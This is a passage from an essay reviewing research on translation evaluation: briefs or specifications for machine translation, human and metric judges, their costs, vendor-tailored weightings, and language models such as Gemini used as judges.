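An experiment with Gemini suggests that it matters whether the judge sees the instruction. When Merx and colleagues hid it, Gemini no longer rated the instructed translations higher for meaning. In French, a gain of 2.4 points became a loss of 2.3, and in Khmer a gain of 1.2 became a loss of 3.4. For example, the word *finalement* in the sarcastic French message has no counterpart in the English, so a judge who hasn't been told about the sarcasm might count it as an error. The team has no human ratings made without the instruction, so it is unclear which of Gemini's ratings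 people would agree with. Such human ratings would be a much better test of whether generic scores are enough.

*Context is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments* (Kim, 2025) provides some further support for generic scores. Two professional translators assessed 300 sentences translated from English into Korean. They gave each translation an overall mark, a score for errors, and a rating for how well it handled matters that depend on context, such as style and forms of address. The context ratings explained only 11% of the variation in the overall marks. Adding the error scores raised this to 54%.

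However, Kim studied context in the surrounding text, and the translators weren't judging for a particular reader. Someone who doesn't know that a text message will be evidence in a dispute has no reason to mark its translation down for being too helpful. Kim's results therefore suggest that the surrounding text seldom changes a general opinion of a translation, but knowing the translation's purpose could still change that opinion a great deal.

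### Investor reports from 33 companies

Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, used a brief, which they call a specification, for both translating and judging. It has eight parts. Every project needs the purpose, audience and style, and some may also need terminology, legal requirements, cultural adaptation, length and layout, or regional conventions. They recommend that everyone involved agree on the specification before translation starts, or at least before evaluation.

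They tested the method on statements of corporate philosophy from 33 large Japanese companies, one from each industry on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The texts averaged about 610 Japanese characters. They compared each company's official English version with four others: Google Translate, ChatGPT with a simple request to translate, ChatGPT with a specification, and Google's version edited by ChatGPT with a specification. The specification called for clear, persuasive English that would make the company attractive to international investors.

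Two bilingual experts counted errors. Because style matters in such texts, the score was:

error score = 0.7 × accuracy errors + 0.8 × language errors + 1.5 × style errors

| Version | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 1.82 | 2.29 |
| ChatGPT, simple request | 1.04 | 1.28 |
| ChatGPT with specification | 0.70 | 1.29 |
| Google edited by ChatGPT with specification | 0.38 | 1.03 |

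Lower scores are better. Both experts put the official translations last. Eighteen native English speakers, nearly all with degrees in fields like accounting or finance, then ranked the five versions by appeal without seeing the Japanese. The version edited by ChatGPT came first most often and the official one came last most often, although Google Translate's version had the worst average rank.

Kayano and Sugawara conclude that translations made to a specification outperform official human ones. This held for these texts, but most of the difference probably didn't come from the specification, since ChatGPT beat the official translations even without one. That may be because, as the paper notes, Japan has too few translators who write English at a high level. The fairest test of the specification's effect is to compare ChatGPT's translations with and without it. Expert 1 found that it clearly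 improved them and Expert 2 found no improvement, while readers had a small but statistically significant preference for the version with the specification.

The readers also couldn't have noticed a mistranslation. The researchers found no serious errors of accuracy, though ChatGPT misread some names and, they admit, occasionally added information that wasn't in the Japanese. A slight error in a sentence about a company's values does little harm, but an investor would care about one in the profit forecast.

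CometKiwi gave the official translations the lowest score, which matched the experts' judgment, but it gave Google Translate the highest, 0.830. ChatGPT with the specification got 0.821, and the edited version, which people liked best, got 0.810. The differences are small, but a company that relied on the metric would have picked the version that readers ranked lowest on average.

### What a brief costs

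A brief takes little work to write. Those in Merx and colleagues' study were one to three sentences long, and a language model had drafted most of the text. The team also had models write their own instructions after reading the paragraph around each sentence. These instructions achieved 71% to 80% of the improvement in fit that the curated ones did. This approach would help people who use a free app and don't think to write a brief, though a model can only guess the purpose from the text. Given the practice's message, it would presumably write instructions for a translation meant for a patient, not for the lawyer.

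Finding good judges is much more expensive. Kayano and Sugawara recruited 24 experts to count errors, but only two finished. They took this as a sign of how demanding the work is, but low pay probably contributed too. The experts were offered £40 for about four and a half hours, or less than £9 an hour. Kim paid three translators $30 an hour, and all of them completed the main task.

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) show in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* how much time careful judging takes. Thirteen professional translators, working without time pressure, rated the human translation and the output of seven MT systems from WMT's 2024 English-to-Russian test. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translated segment, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's annotators, and found 4.66 errors per segment instead of 0.65. At their median pace, rating the 3,976 translations would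 have taken about 420 hours instead of 38.

The extra time changed the result. WMT's overall scores for these texts couldn't reliably separate seven of the eight versions, and they ranked the human translation third. The professionals' scores separated the versions into seven groups and put the human translation narrowly first. Most of the researchers work for Yandex, whose system was among those tested, but it came fifth in both rankings.

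The professionals in their study achieved all this without a brief. A second group with good English used WMT's own ESA method and found 3.34 errors per segment, so choosing better annotators helped more than changing the method. An organisation that can afford only one improvement should probably hire better judges before spending money on briefs. But it can do both, since even the best annotator can't guess who the readers are, and telling them takes a few minutes.

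Small samples are harder to avoid. If WMT divided 400 ratings of a system among eight purposes, each would get 50, and the margins of error would be almost three times as wide (√8 ≈ 2.8). Evaluators can save some work by having people judge the same translations under several briefs, because the source texts and much of the accuracy checking stay the same. They can also write briefs only for the uses where a mistake would be serious and rely on a general test for the rest.

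### Comparing results and preventing tailored briefs

Estrella and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation designed for one context is harder to reuse in another. A score of 80 for text messages to patients can't be compared with a score of 80 for legal evidence. But the comparison within a single test is still fair if testers give every system the same brief. Hospitals could also pool their results if they agreed on a common brief for discharge instructions. Reporting separate scores for meaning and fit, as Merx and colleagues do, keeps one figure that can be compared more widely.

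A vendor could also write a brief that suits its own product. Even the weights can decide the winner. Suppose translation A has three accuracy errors and translation B has two style errors. Kayano and Sugawara give different weights for a financial report, with 1.0 for accuracy and 0.5 for style:

| Weights | Translation A | Translation B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate philosophy | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 | 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 | A |
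| Financial report | 3 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | B |

Both sets of weights are reasonable for their purpose, which makes it easy to choose the more convenient one afterwards. Kayano and Sugawara's comparison has a milder form of this problem. They wrote the specification and gave it to ChatGPT, but the companies' translators had never seen it. A translator whose employer wanted a version close to the Japanese could have done exactly what was asked and still ranked last.

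Evaluators can prevent most of this by publishing the brief and the weights before anyone translates, and by giving them to every system and human translator in the comparison. Ideally, someone who represents the readers would write the brief. A generic benchmark isn't neutral either, because its organisers also choose the texts and decide what counts as an error, but they don't have to say which readers they have in mind.

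### Language models as judges

Using a language model to judge the translations would solve the problem of cost, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. In Merx and colleagues' study, Gemini's scores for fit, the criterion that a brief adds, correlated with the human rater's at 0.82 in French, but only 0.57 in Ukrainian and 0.54 in Khmer. Its scores for meaning were closer to the human ones in every language.

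Gemini had also drafted the instructions, and Google makes both Gemini and Gemma. A shared standard for how a casual message should sound could make the translations look better than they are. The team repeated the main experiments with Alibaba's Qwen models and found similar gains. This rules out a simple bias towards Google's translations, but Gemini still did the judging.

Several models can agree with one another and still differ from the people they stand in for. In another part of Kim's study, translators and OpenAI models selected the three most important translation skills for each sentence. The two models that agreed most had an overlap of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the pair of translators who agreed most. The highest overlap between a model and a translator was 0.41.

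Merx and colleagues' most trustworthy evidence comes from a test with an answer key. It used sentences whose translation depends on a person's gender, which only the previous sentence revealed. The 27-billion-parameter model got the gender right in 47.0% of cases when it saw the sentence alone, 67.5% when it also saw the context, and 72.9% when an instruction stated the gender. The instructions clearly helped, since the scores didn't depend on a model's judgment. But this kind of test works only where a brief has one correct answer, so Khmer readers still need to judge whether a message is too harsh for them.
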